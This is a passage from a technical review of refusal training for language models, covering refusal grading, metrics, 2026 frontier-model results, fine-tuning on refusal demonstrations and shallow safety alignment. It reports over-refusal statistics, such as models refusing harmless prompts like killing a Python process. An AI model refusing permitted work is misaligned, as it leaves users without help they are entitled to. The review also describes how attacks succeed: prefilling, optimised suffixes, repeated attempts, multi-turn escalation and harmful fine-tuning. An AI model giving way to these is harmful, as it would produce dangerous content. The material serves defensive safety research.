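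Grading errors matter most when the true rate is low. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and the grader makes errors at the rates in the table for Llama 3 70B, the measured rate would be about 13%, mostly false alarms. Plain refusals are easier to grade than the responses in that comparison, so the real distortion would probably be smaller. Even so, a difference of one or two points between safe models may come entirely from grading errors.

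For over-refusal, the accuracy of keyword matching depends on how the model phrases its refusals. Cui and colleagues found that its results were within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's judgements for one version of GPT-3.5, and within 1.2 points for Llama 3 70B. Jordan found much larger errors across 7,664 prompts. Keyword matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% from the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7%, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because that model declined in more conversational language.

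Detecting refusals by keyword can bias a comparison between training methods. Fine-tuning on refusal demonstrations tends to teach a model their wording, so a list of stock phrases will catch most of its refusals. A model trained with a reward may word its refusals differently. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the same keyword list for harmful and harmless prompts. Each refusal that the list misses makes the model look less safe on the harmful prompts, or less over-cautious on the harmless ones.

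### Combining the two error rates

Many papers report one result for jailbreaks and one for over-refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports results on HarmBench under four attacks and on the safe half of XSTest. OR-Bench was less suitable as a test because the training data included prompts from it. The two results can be combined into a single score, such as an F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that the model handles safely and the share of harmless ones that it answers.

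Suppose that model A is safer and model B is more helpful, and that one request in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on harmful prompts | 99% | 92% |
| Answers harmless prompts | 80% | 92% |
| F1 score | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| Wrong refusals per 1,000 requests | about 200 | about 80 |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | 0.01 | 0.08 |

B has the higher F1 score, but F1 doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs or how much damage each error does. With these figures, switching from A to B would prevent about 1,700 wrong refusals for every additional harmful answer. The F1 scores would be the same whether that answer was an insulting joke or helped someone make a weapon, but the switch may be a good trade in the first case and a terrible one in the second.

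The count of wrong refusals is accurate only if the models refuse ordinary requests as often as they refuse the test prompts, but over-refusal sets consist of prompts that models are unusually likely to refuse. If only 1% of harmless requests resemble those in the test, and both models answer all the others, A wrongly refuses about 2 requests in 1,000 and B about 0.8. Switching from A to B then prevents only 17 wrong refusals for each additional harmful answer. A developer needs to estimate how common such prompts are in real traffic to know which calculation is closer.

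Harmful answers are rare, but they add up over many requests. A gives 10 per million requests, and B gives 80. These figures are based on treating harmful requests as independent, but in practice one determined person may send hundreds of them.

Simple averages can be just as misleading. Xue and colleagues combined attack success and over-refusal into one score, where lower is better. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed scored 89.95 before one kind of refusal training and 90.04 after it. The score barely changed because the average attack success rate fell from 83% to 0.5% while the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 7% to 90%. Developers should therefore report the two rates separately.

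### Results for frontier models in 2026

Jordan's results give both kinds of figure for recent models from three leading companies. Each model received every prompt once in August 2026, with no jailbreak added. A response counted as a refusal only if two judges from other companies agreed. Some requests got no written response because the company's own filter blocked them. The table lists these blocks separately for Claude Opus 5, the only model with a substantial rate of them.

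| Test | Opus 5, blocked by filter | Opus 5, refused | GPT-5.6 sol, refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts* | | | | |
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| *Harmful prompts* | | | | |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 18.6% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
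| StrongREJECT | 16.3% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench | 34.6% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

Counting requests blocked by the filter changes the ranking on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Opus 5 wrote fewer refusals than the other two models, but with blocks included, its users would have gone without an answer 23.6% of the time. That would be the highest rate of the three even if every block Jordan recorded for the other two had occurred on this test. A block and a refusal have the same effect on the user, but only written refusals show whether refusal training worked, because training the model can't correct the filter's mistakes.

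Over-refusal also remains common on the harder sets, even though XSTest results suggest it has almost disappeared. Some smaller models did worse than larger ones, but not all. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 refused 45% of the FalseReject prompts, about three times the rate of written refusals for Opus 5, while Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash refused only 15%, against 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Attack success rates can't be calculated from the refusal rates on harmful prompts, because a response that wasn't counted as a refusal may still be harmless. GPT-5.6 sol refused 71% of the HarmBench prompts. The other 29% may include blocks, responses on which the judges disagreed, and safe completions, which give as much help as the policy allows without refusing outright. To find out how many were harmful, a tester would need a grader that examines what the responses contain.

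### What a fixed suite cannot show

A good score on a fixed suite shows that the prompts in it mostly failed. An adaptive attacker, who studies the model's responses and changes approach, can use any other prompt. For a given harmful request, the best attack that exists is at least as successful as the best attack in the suite, so the suite gives a minimum for what such an attacker could achieve.

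A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on which attacks are used. Chao and colleagues tested Llama 2 with four. Prompts rewritten by another model and a popular handwritten template never succeeded, and optimised text succeeded 3% of the time. A suite with only these three attacks would have made the model look almost fully robust. The fourth attack, which combined a handwritten template with an automated search, succeeded on 90% of the harmful behaviours. Tests of a new defence have the same problem when they reuse prompts from attacks on the undefended model, because those prompts were not designed to get around the defence.

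Attackers can also try many methods and keep whichever one works. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the best single attack on GPT-4o scored an average of 0.74 out of 1. Choosing the best of the 37 attacks for each prompt raised the average to 0.95. Attackers can also repeat the same attack. Even if it works only 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success.

Most test suites send each prompt in a new conversation, but earlier turns can change the response. Jordan asked models for critical opinions about types of institution, such as which was the worst at admitting mistakes. Opus 5 answered 29% of these questions when they came first, and 66% when they followed a more extreme version that the model had usually refused. GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead became less likely to answer, and Opus 5 did not answer more often on prompts from public safety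 tests. Scores from single prompts can therefore overstate or understate how often a model refuses in longer conversations.

Even without an attacker, a fixed suite can also miss failures because it has a limited number of prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts could still fail on nearly 1% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fixed suites remain useful for comparing two versions of a model, because both are tested on the same prompts. Before release, a developer also needs people or programs to attack the finished model, with enough time to adapt to its defences.

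## Fine-tuning on a few hundred refusal examples

Once a developer has a policy, labelled prompts and tests, the quickest way to train refusals is to add a few hundred refusal examples to the supervised fine-tuning data. Most of the work is writing and checking the examples.

### The procedure

1. Choose a few hundred to a few thousand harmful requests that cover every refusal category in the content policy.
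2. Write a refusal for each in the style that the behaviour policy sets. Developers often have another model, the teacher, write the refusals, and then check them by hand. Training on a teacher's responses is a form of distillation.
3. Add boundary prompts with full answers. Some early projects skipped this step.
4. Mix these examples into a larger set of ordinary instructions and responses, so that the model also learns to help.
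5. Fine-tune the model for a few epochs, or passes through the data.
6. Measure harmful answers, over-refusal and general ability, then adjust the number of refusal demonstrations and repeat.

Several of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes the fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns becomes

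$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, $d$ is 4,096, so a full matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If $r$ is 4, $B$ and $A$ together have about 33,000 entries.

### The founding experiment

In 2023, many open models had learned to follow instructions from data that contained almost no refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) examined one such model, a LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on a general dataset called Alpaca. They looked at 50 of its responses to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

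The team knew of no public set of refusal demonstrations for instruction tuning, so they made one. They took 2,000 random questions from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful output and used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction. For example, a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 also generated a safe response to each, usually a refusal, and the team reviewed the responses by hand.

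They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture with LoRA for four epochs. Each run took 600 to 700 updates on two GPUs. The table gives the general-ability results for LLaMA 7B. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. AlpacaEval measures how often ChatGPT preferred the model's response to one from an older OpenAI model.

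| Safety examples | Share of training data | BoolQ | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 79.7 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 79.8 | 33.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

None of these scores falls steadily as the number of safety examples rises, and the differences on AlpacaEval are small enough to be chance.

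Bianchi and colleagues scored the responses for harmfulness with OpenAI's moderation tool and with a model trained to predict human ratings from 0 to 4. Scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and the team concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce harm substantially. With 500, the average predicted rating on malicious instructions was 1.22. The other two models followed a similar pattern.

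Over-refusal rose as well. The team tested for it with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, including one about killing weeds. LLaMA 7B trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of these prompts. The general-ability scores didn't reflect this because those benchmarks don't include borderline prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few prompts like those in XSTest.

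Models trained on the original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on those questions rewritten as instructions. An even mix of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. Even the model trained without safety data usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to.

The harmfulness scores are approximate. The rating model had been trained only on attempts to provoke harm, and at first it rated ordinary helpful responses as harmful. After the team retrained it with 2,000 helpful examples, the safety-tuned models were still rated safer. The experiment tested only plain requests, and the team expected skilled attackers to find jailbreaks.

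### Repeating it on newer models

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusal demonstrations written by GPT-4o, so refusals made up 4.8% of the data. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B responded safely to more than 90% of 938 harmful prompts. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B responded safely to about 75%, although the figure in the full results below is 72%. All three models refused more than 20% of the safe XSTest prompts.

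| Model | Safe on harmful prompts | Refused, XSTest | Refused, OR-Bench | Refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 27% | 28% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 34% | 66% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 21% | 41% | 6% |

OR-Bench and CoCoNot both contain harmless prompts that look harmful. The two larger models were almost equally safe, but Qwen2.5-7B refused far more of the OR-Bench prompts than the other. A developer therefore can't assume that the number of refusal examples that worked for one model will suit another.

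In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned four newer models on only 1,000 general examples mixed with 100, 200 or 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' refusal demonstrations. The refusals made up 9%, 17% or 33% of the data. The table gives refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B with general examples from either Alpaca, which a model wrote, or Dolly, which people wrote.

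| Refusal demonstrations | Alpaca: harmful prompts | Alpaca: safe XSTest prompts | Dolly: harmful prompts | Dolly: safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 9% | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 82% | 22% | 87% | 17% |
| 200 | 88% | 25% | 91% | 16% |
| 500 | 91% | 34% | 92% | 19% |

The first 100 demonstrations brought most of the safety gain. With Alpaca as the general data, going from 100 to 500 raised the refusal rate by 9 points on harmful prompts and 12 points on safe ones. With Dolly, the model was just as safe but refused fewer safe prompts, so the choice of general data affects over-refusal too. Small differences may be noise, since Mistral 7B with Dolly refused 87% of harmful prompts after 100 demonstrations, 67% after 200 and 87% after 500.

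An and colleagues also trained models on responses alone. Gemma 2 9B, trained on Alpaca responses and 500 refusals, refused 88% of harmful prompts, compared with 92% when trained on prompt-response pairs. The training didn't show which requests the refusals answered, so the model must already have been able to recognise many harmful requests. This helps to explain why so few examples can be enough. But other models did worse without the prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 62%, compared with 91% when trained on pairs.

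### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer, so its refusal demonstrations usually need both parts. Developers have made many small reasoning models by fine-tuning ordinary models on responses from a larger one, such as DeepSeek-R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this distillation made the fine-tuned models less safe than they had been before in every test. The reasoning could also contain harmful material that did not appear in the final answer. Distilled models therefore need more safety training, and a grader has to check their reasoning as well as their answers.

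In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 demonstrations for these models. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote reasoning and an answer for each instruction, using a prompt that included the policy for that instruction's category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team selected 1,000 of these, balancing topics and sources.

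Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Across five distilled models, fine-tuning raised the average share of safe responses on four safety benchmarks by 40 percentage points and lowered the average score on five reasoning benchmarks by 1.1 points. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In tests on the two smallest models, an average of 92% of responses were safe after fine-tuning on STAR-1, compared with 80% for 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had scored lower and 71% for SafeChain, an older set of 40,000 examples.

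The demonstrations also have to match the way the model normally responds. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1, the safety rate of the smallest distilled model fell from 90% to 54%. For the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, removing the reasoning raised the rate from 91% to 98%. Two models trained on STAR-1 also refused about 31% of the safe XSTest prompts on average.

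Fine-tuning on demonstrations that end in a refusal can still fail to make a model refuse reliably. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected DeepSeek-R1's responses. They kept 1,000 responses that a safety classifier had classified as safe, added 100 harmless XSTest prompts with answers, and fine-tuned four reasoning models on the combined set. The average attack success rate fell only from 59% to 41%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B fell from 60% to 58%.

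The researchers traced the problem to five patterns in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

- It didn't recognise that the request was harmful.
- It considered giving the harmful content.
- It ruled out the harmful content but considered going along with the rest of the prompt.
- It mentioned harmful details while explaining the danger.
- It reached one conclusion and then gave an answer that contradicted it.

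The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of responses that considered going along with the rest of the prompt doubled, from 33% to 66%. In such a response, the model might refuse to explain how to make a bomb but still offer to write the detective story the user had wrapped around the request. Zhang and colleagues call this weak vacillation, and they tested its effect on a seven-billion-parameter model with sets of 250 examples. Removing all the other patterns didn't lower the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%.

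Filtering out all five patterns would have left only 6.6% of the responses. The team instead told DeepSeek-R1 to assess the risk first, refuse harmful requests immediately and not look for other ways to comply. They also tried shorter reasoning from GPT-4o and a fixed refusal with no reasoning. The table gives averages for the four models.

| Safety training | Attack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning benchmarks |
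|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 2% | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1, default prompt | 41% | 2% | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter instructions | 6% | 8% | 63 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 7% | 7% | 64 |
| GPT-4o, checklist of harms | 4% | 9% | 64 |
| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 32% | 5% | 56 |

Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning and used less than half the text. The fixed refusal was much less reliable. Models trained on it sometimes failed to spot a harmful request, reasoned as usual and then complied. Training on the fixed refusal also cut the largest model's score on a mathematics test from 92% to 52%.

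The safety test used only 50 harmful requests, so small gaps between the methods mean little. The results may also understate over-refusal, because the 100 harmless training prompts came from the same set as the test prompts. One version of the seven-billion-parameter model, trained without those 100 prompts, refused 55% of the test prompts. The shared source may also partly explain why the model trained with them refused only 7%, while a STAR-1 model of the same size refused 34%.

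### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, which creates a weakness. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 330 harmful instructions, and 96% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first words of its response. The pretrained Llama 2 7B, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%, because pretraining had already taught the model how such a sentence usually continues. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment.

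The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ shows why this is fragile:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the response and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the response, so the probability of the rest depends only on the second factor, which may hardly have changed. This is easy on a model that attackers run themselves, and some companies' interfaces also let users start the response. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers without an attack, but 42% of its answers were harmful when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful response.

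Neither human demonstrations nor ordinary reinforcement learning is likely to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People don't naturally write responses that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises what would follow one.

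Qi and colleagues therefore wrote such examples artificially. They collected 256 harmful prompts, each with a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to refuse after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

In half the cases $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal demonstration. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers the refusal but not the harmful opening, so the model doesn't learn to write the opening. The second term uses ordinary prompts $x'$ with the model's own earlier responses $y'$, to keep its other behaviour the same. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already had safety training.

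| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's AlpacaEval score fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal. Attacks using optimised text still succeeded almost one time in five.

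Shallow refusals are also easy to remove by further fine-tuning. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%. Fine-tuning the same model on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised the rate to 23%. When Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of the model's answers, the rates were about 5% and 3% respectively. Developers should repeat the safety tests after any later fine-tuning, even on harmless tasks.

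*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening words of a response. It recommends teaching models to recover at any point in a response once they recognise harm.

A model may already be able to recognize harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer as the response grew longer. A model can therefore continue writing harmful text even when its internal state contains a strong signal that the text is harmful.

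Other training methods can also affect more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of harmful responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation and states a decision before it replies. Training mainly changed the tokens in and around this assessment, so safety depended less on the first words.

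### The case for a small pass

Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of refusal examples takes little compute. It needs no reward model and no sampling during training, and the runs described above took hundreds of updates or less than an hour. A developer can therefore try several amounts of refusal data and use test results to choose between them.

One person can also read all the data, since checking 500 demonstrations at a minute each would take a little over eight hours. If the finished model refuses oddly, the team can search the demonstrations for a likely cause, correct them and train again. Teams can also train several models on the same set, as An and colleagues showed when they reused the 2023 refusals.

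### Fixed targets and the teacher's data

This method is simple, but its targets are fixed. A good refusal gets no credit if its wording differs from the demonstration, and someone has to rewrite the demonstrations if the behaviour policy changes. The demonstrations also can't correct mistakes that nobody anticipated, as with the question about the Python process.

The model also copies the teacher's judgement. GPT-3.5, the teacher in Bianchi and colleagues' data, refused to compose a list of the worst insults. Under a policy that allows such lists, training on that refusal teaches the model to over-refuse. The team saw another kind of copying in MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included conversations that Anthropic had collected for training reward models. MPT-7B-Chat often answered malicious requests by saying it didn't understand the question, a common reply in those conversations.

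Changing the teacher can change both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate, even with the same instructions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro under the stricter instructions, the seven-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 7% to 15% and its over-refusal rate from 7% to 13%. For short reasoning, the model taught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher attack success rate than the one taught by GPT-4o (15% against 7%) but refused fewer harmless prompts (8% against 12%). These differences justify training on a small sample from each of several teachers before paying for a full set.

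## Why refusals spread to harmless requests, and how to limit it

Training on refusal demonstrations usually increases over-refusal, even when every demonstrated refusal is correct. Xue and colleagues trace this to the harmless wording inside harmful requests. Suppose a user wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the demonstration pairs the whole request with a refusal, including the plea for help, the plan to make a video and the product to endorse. The model can then learn to associate these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers, with refusing.

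### Removing the harm from the training requests

Their test used a loss that weights refusals against answers:

$$L=\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(x_h^i,y_r^i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(x_b^j,y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request with its refusal $y_r$, $x_b$ is a harmless request with its answer $y_a$, and $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood from the supervised pass. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the refusal term and the harmless term. At $\alpha=1$ the harmless examples have no effect, and at $\alpha=0.2$ their term has four times the weight of the refusal term.

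The team then had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for ways to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal an office's sensitive documents became a request for ways to get the documents out legally and securely. GPT-4o also reworded each sanitised request in three versions, each further from the original than the last. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused these requests before and after fine-tuning.

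| Harmless request | Before training | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped, such as "legally" | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Freely reworded, with no filing cabinet | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

With $\alpha=1$, the model refused almost everything on the list. At $\alpha=0.2$, distance from the training data mattered more, and refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the wording moved further away. Refusals fell more steeply, from 67% to 32%, in Llama 2 after it was trained, as in Qi and colleagues' work, on refusals that follow a compliant opening. Some of the decline may be because the freest rewrites are also vaguer and milder.

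Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model's internal states. They compared ordinary chat requests from the Koala dataset with the refusal triggers most similar to each. The requests that the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers than the requests it answered.

### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

If harmless wording causes the problem, the training data should include answered requests with that same wording. Xue and colleagues therefore used the sanitised requests as their harmless examples. Only 248 of them replaced about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca. These are the results for Llama 3:

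| Test | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusals of harmless prompts* | | | |
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database code) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| *Attack success* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
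| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |

The matched examples almost eliminated refusals of mathematics problems, but the model still refused more than half of the boundary prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. It also became less safe, giving about 29 more harmful answers to SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5, whose refusals on the OR-Bench subset fell from 99.55% to 51.55% while attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 0.45% to 4.85%.

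Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before training, but the supervised results for these two models don't support that. Llama 3 refused four times as many Koala requests as it had before training. The comparison with generic data may also exaggerate the method's benefit, because the baseline model refuses 96% of school mathematics problems. That is unusually bad, since Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals with a similar amount of Alpaca data and saw no loss of general ability. The GSM8K figures measure refusals, not correct answers, so they don't show whether 248 examples are enough to preserve the model's mathematical ability.

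The examples have to match closely. When the team trained on versions of the sanitised requests with one detail dropped, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. With the freely reworded versions, refusals reached 60%, about as bad as with Alpaca. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4% in both cases. Matched examples also reduced over-refusal when Xue and colleagues used them in reinforcement learning.

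*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) tested matched examples on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model was supposed to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda aimed at a particular group, but answer factual questions about the same political topics. Training only on refusals of harmful political requests raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74% in one version, even though XSTest isn't about politics.

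In a separate comparison, the team added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. Refusals of new harmless prompts near the boundary fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals of their harmful partners also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The source of the answers may also matter. When the model's own checked answers to general harmless prompts replaced answers from another dataset, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% and unsafe responses rose modestly. The two datasets differed in other ways, so the source may not explain the whole drop in refusals.

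A harmless request can also resemble a harmful one in its framing. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with harmless requests that use the role-play or hypothetical scenarios common in jailbreaks. To get answers for training, the method samples four responses from the model and keeps one that isn't a refusal. An eight-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, but the method had to drop 9% of the prompts because all four responses were refusals. If every prompt had the same chance of a refusal, that would happen only about 0.1% of the time. The refusals must therefore cluster on particular prompts, and the method discards those for which a correct answer would be most useful in training. A developer would have to get those answers from people or another model.

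### Leaving out the stock refusal sentence

Developers can also change the responses in refusal demonstrations. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 refusal demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues. Only the refusals differed between versions of the training data.

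| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: safe XSTest prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: malicious requests answered | Mistral 7B: safe XSTest prompts answered | Mistral 7B: malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale, then stock sentence | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
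| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

The malicious requests in the table come from a set called MaliciousInstruct. Removing the stock sentence made both models answer slightly more of these requests, but it didn't make the models easier to jailbreak. Across four jailbreak suites, Llama's average rate of harmful answers was 20% with rationales only and 21% with rationales plus the stock sentence. Mistral's rates were 15% and 16%.

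A fixed opening seems to be part of the problem, whatever its wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 39% with the apology. Replacing the apology with 15 variants raised the figure to 55%, while rationales alone reached 71%. This fits the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening in response to a few alarming words, whereas a rationale about counterfeiting or burglary depends on what the request asks for.

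In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. With "shoot" as the keyword, the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. With "steal", the share for "steal" prompts fell from 64% to 52%. The result for "money" is less clear, because answers to "money" prompts fell sharply whichever keyword the team chose. Each keyword had only 50 test prompts, so a six-point difference is three prompts.

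After rationale-only training, a model may explain the dangers of blowing up a house without ever saying that it won't help, a practical drawback that these scores don't capture. Such a response would not count as a hard refusal under Mu and colleagues' example policy. A keyword grader would also count many of these responses as harmful answers. Kim and Kim used a model judge instead.

### Reflecting before refusing

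*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the stock refusal but added a short reflection about the request before it. The training set had 1,800 ordinary examples without reflections and 200 harmful requests, each answered with a reflection and then a refusal. Either GPT-4 or the model itself wrote the reflections, and the team compared both versions with plain refusals on 15 pretrained models.

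With reflections from GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 64%, and still answered only 1% of malicious instructions. Reflections from the model itself usually reduced over-refusal less than GPT-4's did and left it slightly less safe. Gemma 2 9B answered 7% of malicious instructions with plain refusals, 10% with its own reflections and 3% with GPT-4's.

Si and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with reflections in different shares of the refusals, then asked it the question about killing a Python process. With no reflections, the model refused. With reflections in half of the refusals, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. With reflections in all of them, it identified the request as a programming task, then recommended the kill command with the process's ID number.

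The gain is consistent with Kim and Kim's finding that a stock sentence does less damage at the end of a response than at the beginning. However, the method adds text whenever a request looks sensitive. It also relies on the model's ability to judge the request, and larger models in the same family benefited more.

### Separating the prompts before refusal training

Lu and colleagues give a different account of the cause. They ask how a training step on one prompt, $x$, changes the response to another, $x'$. For a small step, the change depends on

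$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

where $z(x)$ contains the model's scores for every possible first token of its response, and $\nabla_\theta$ measures how each score responds to a change in the parameters. If $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

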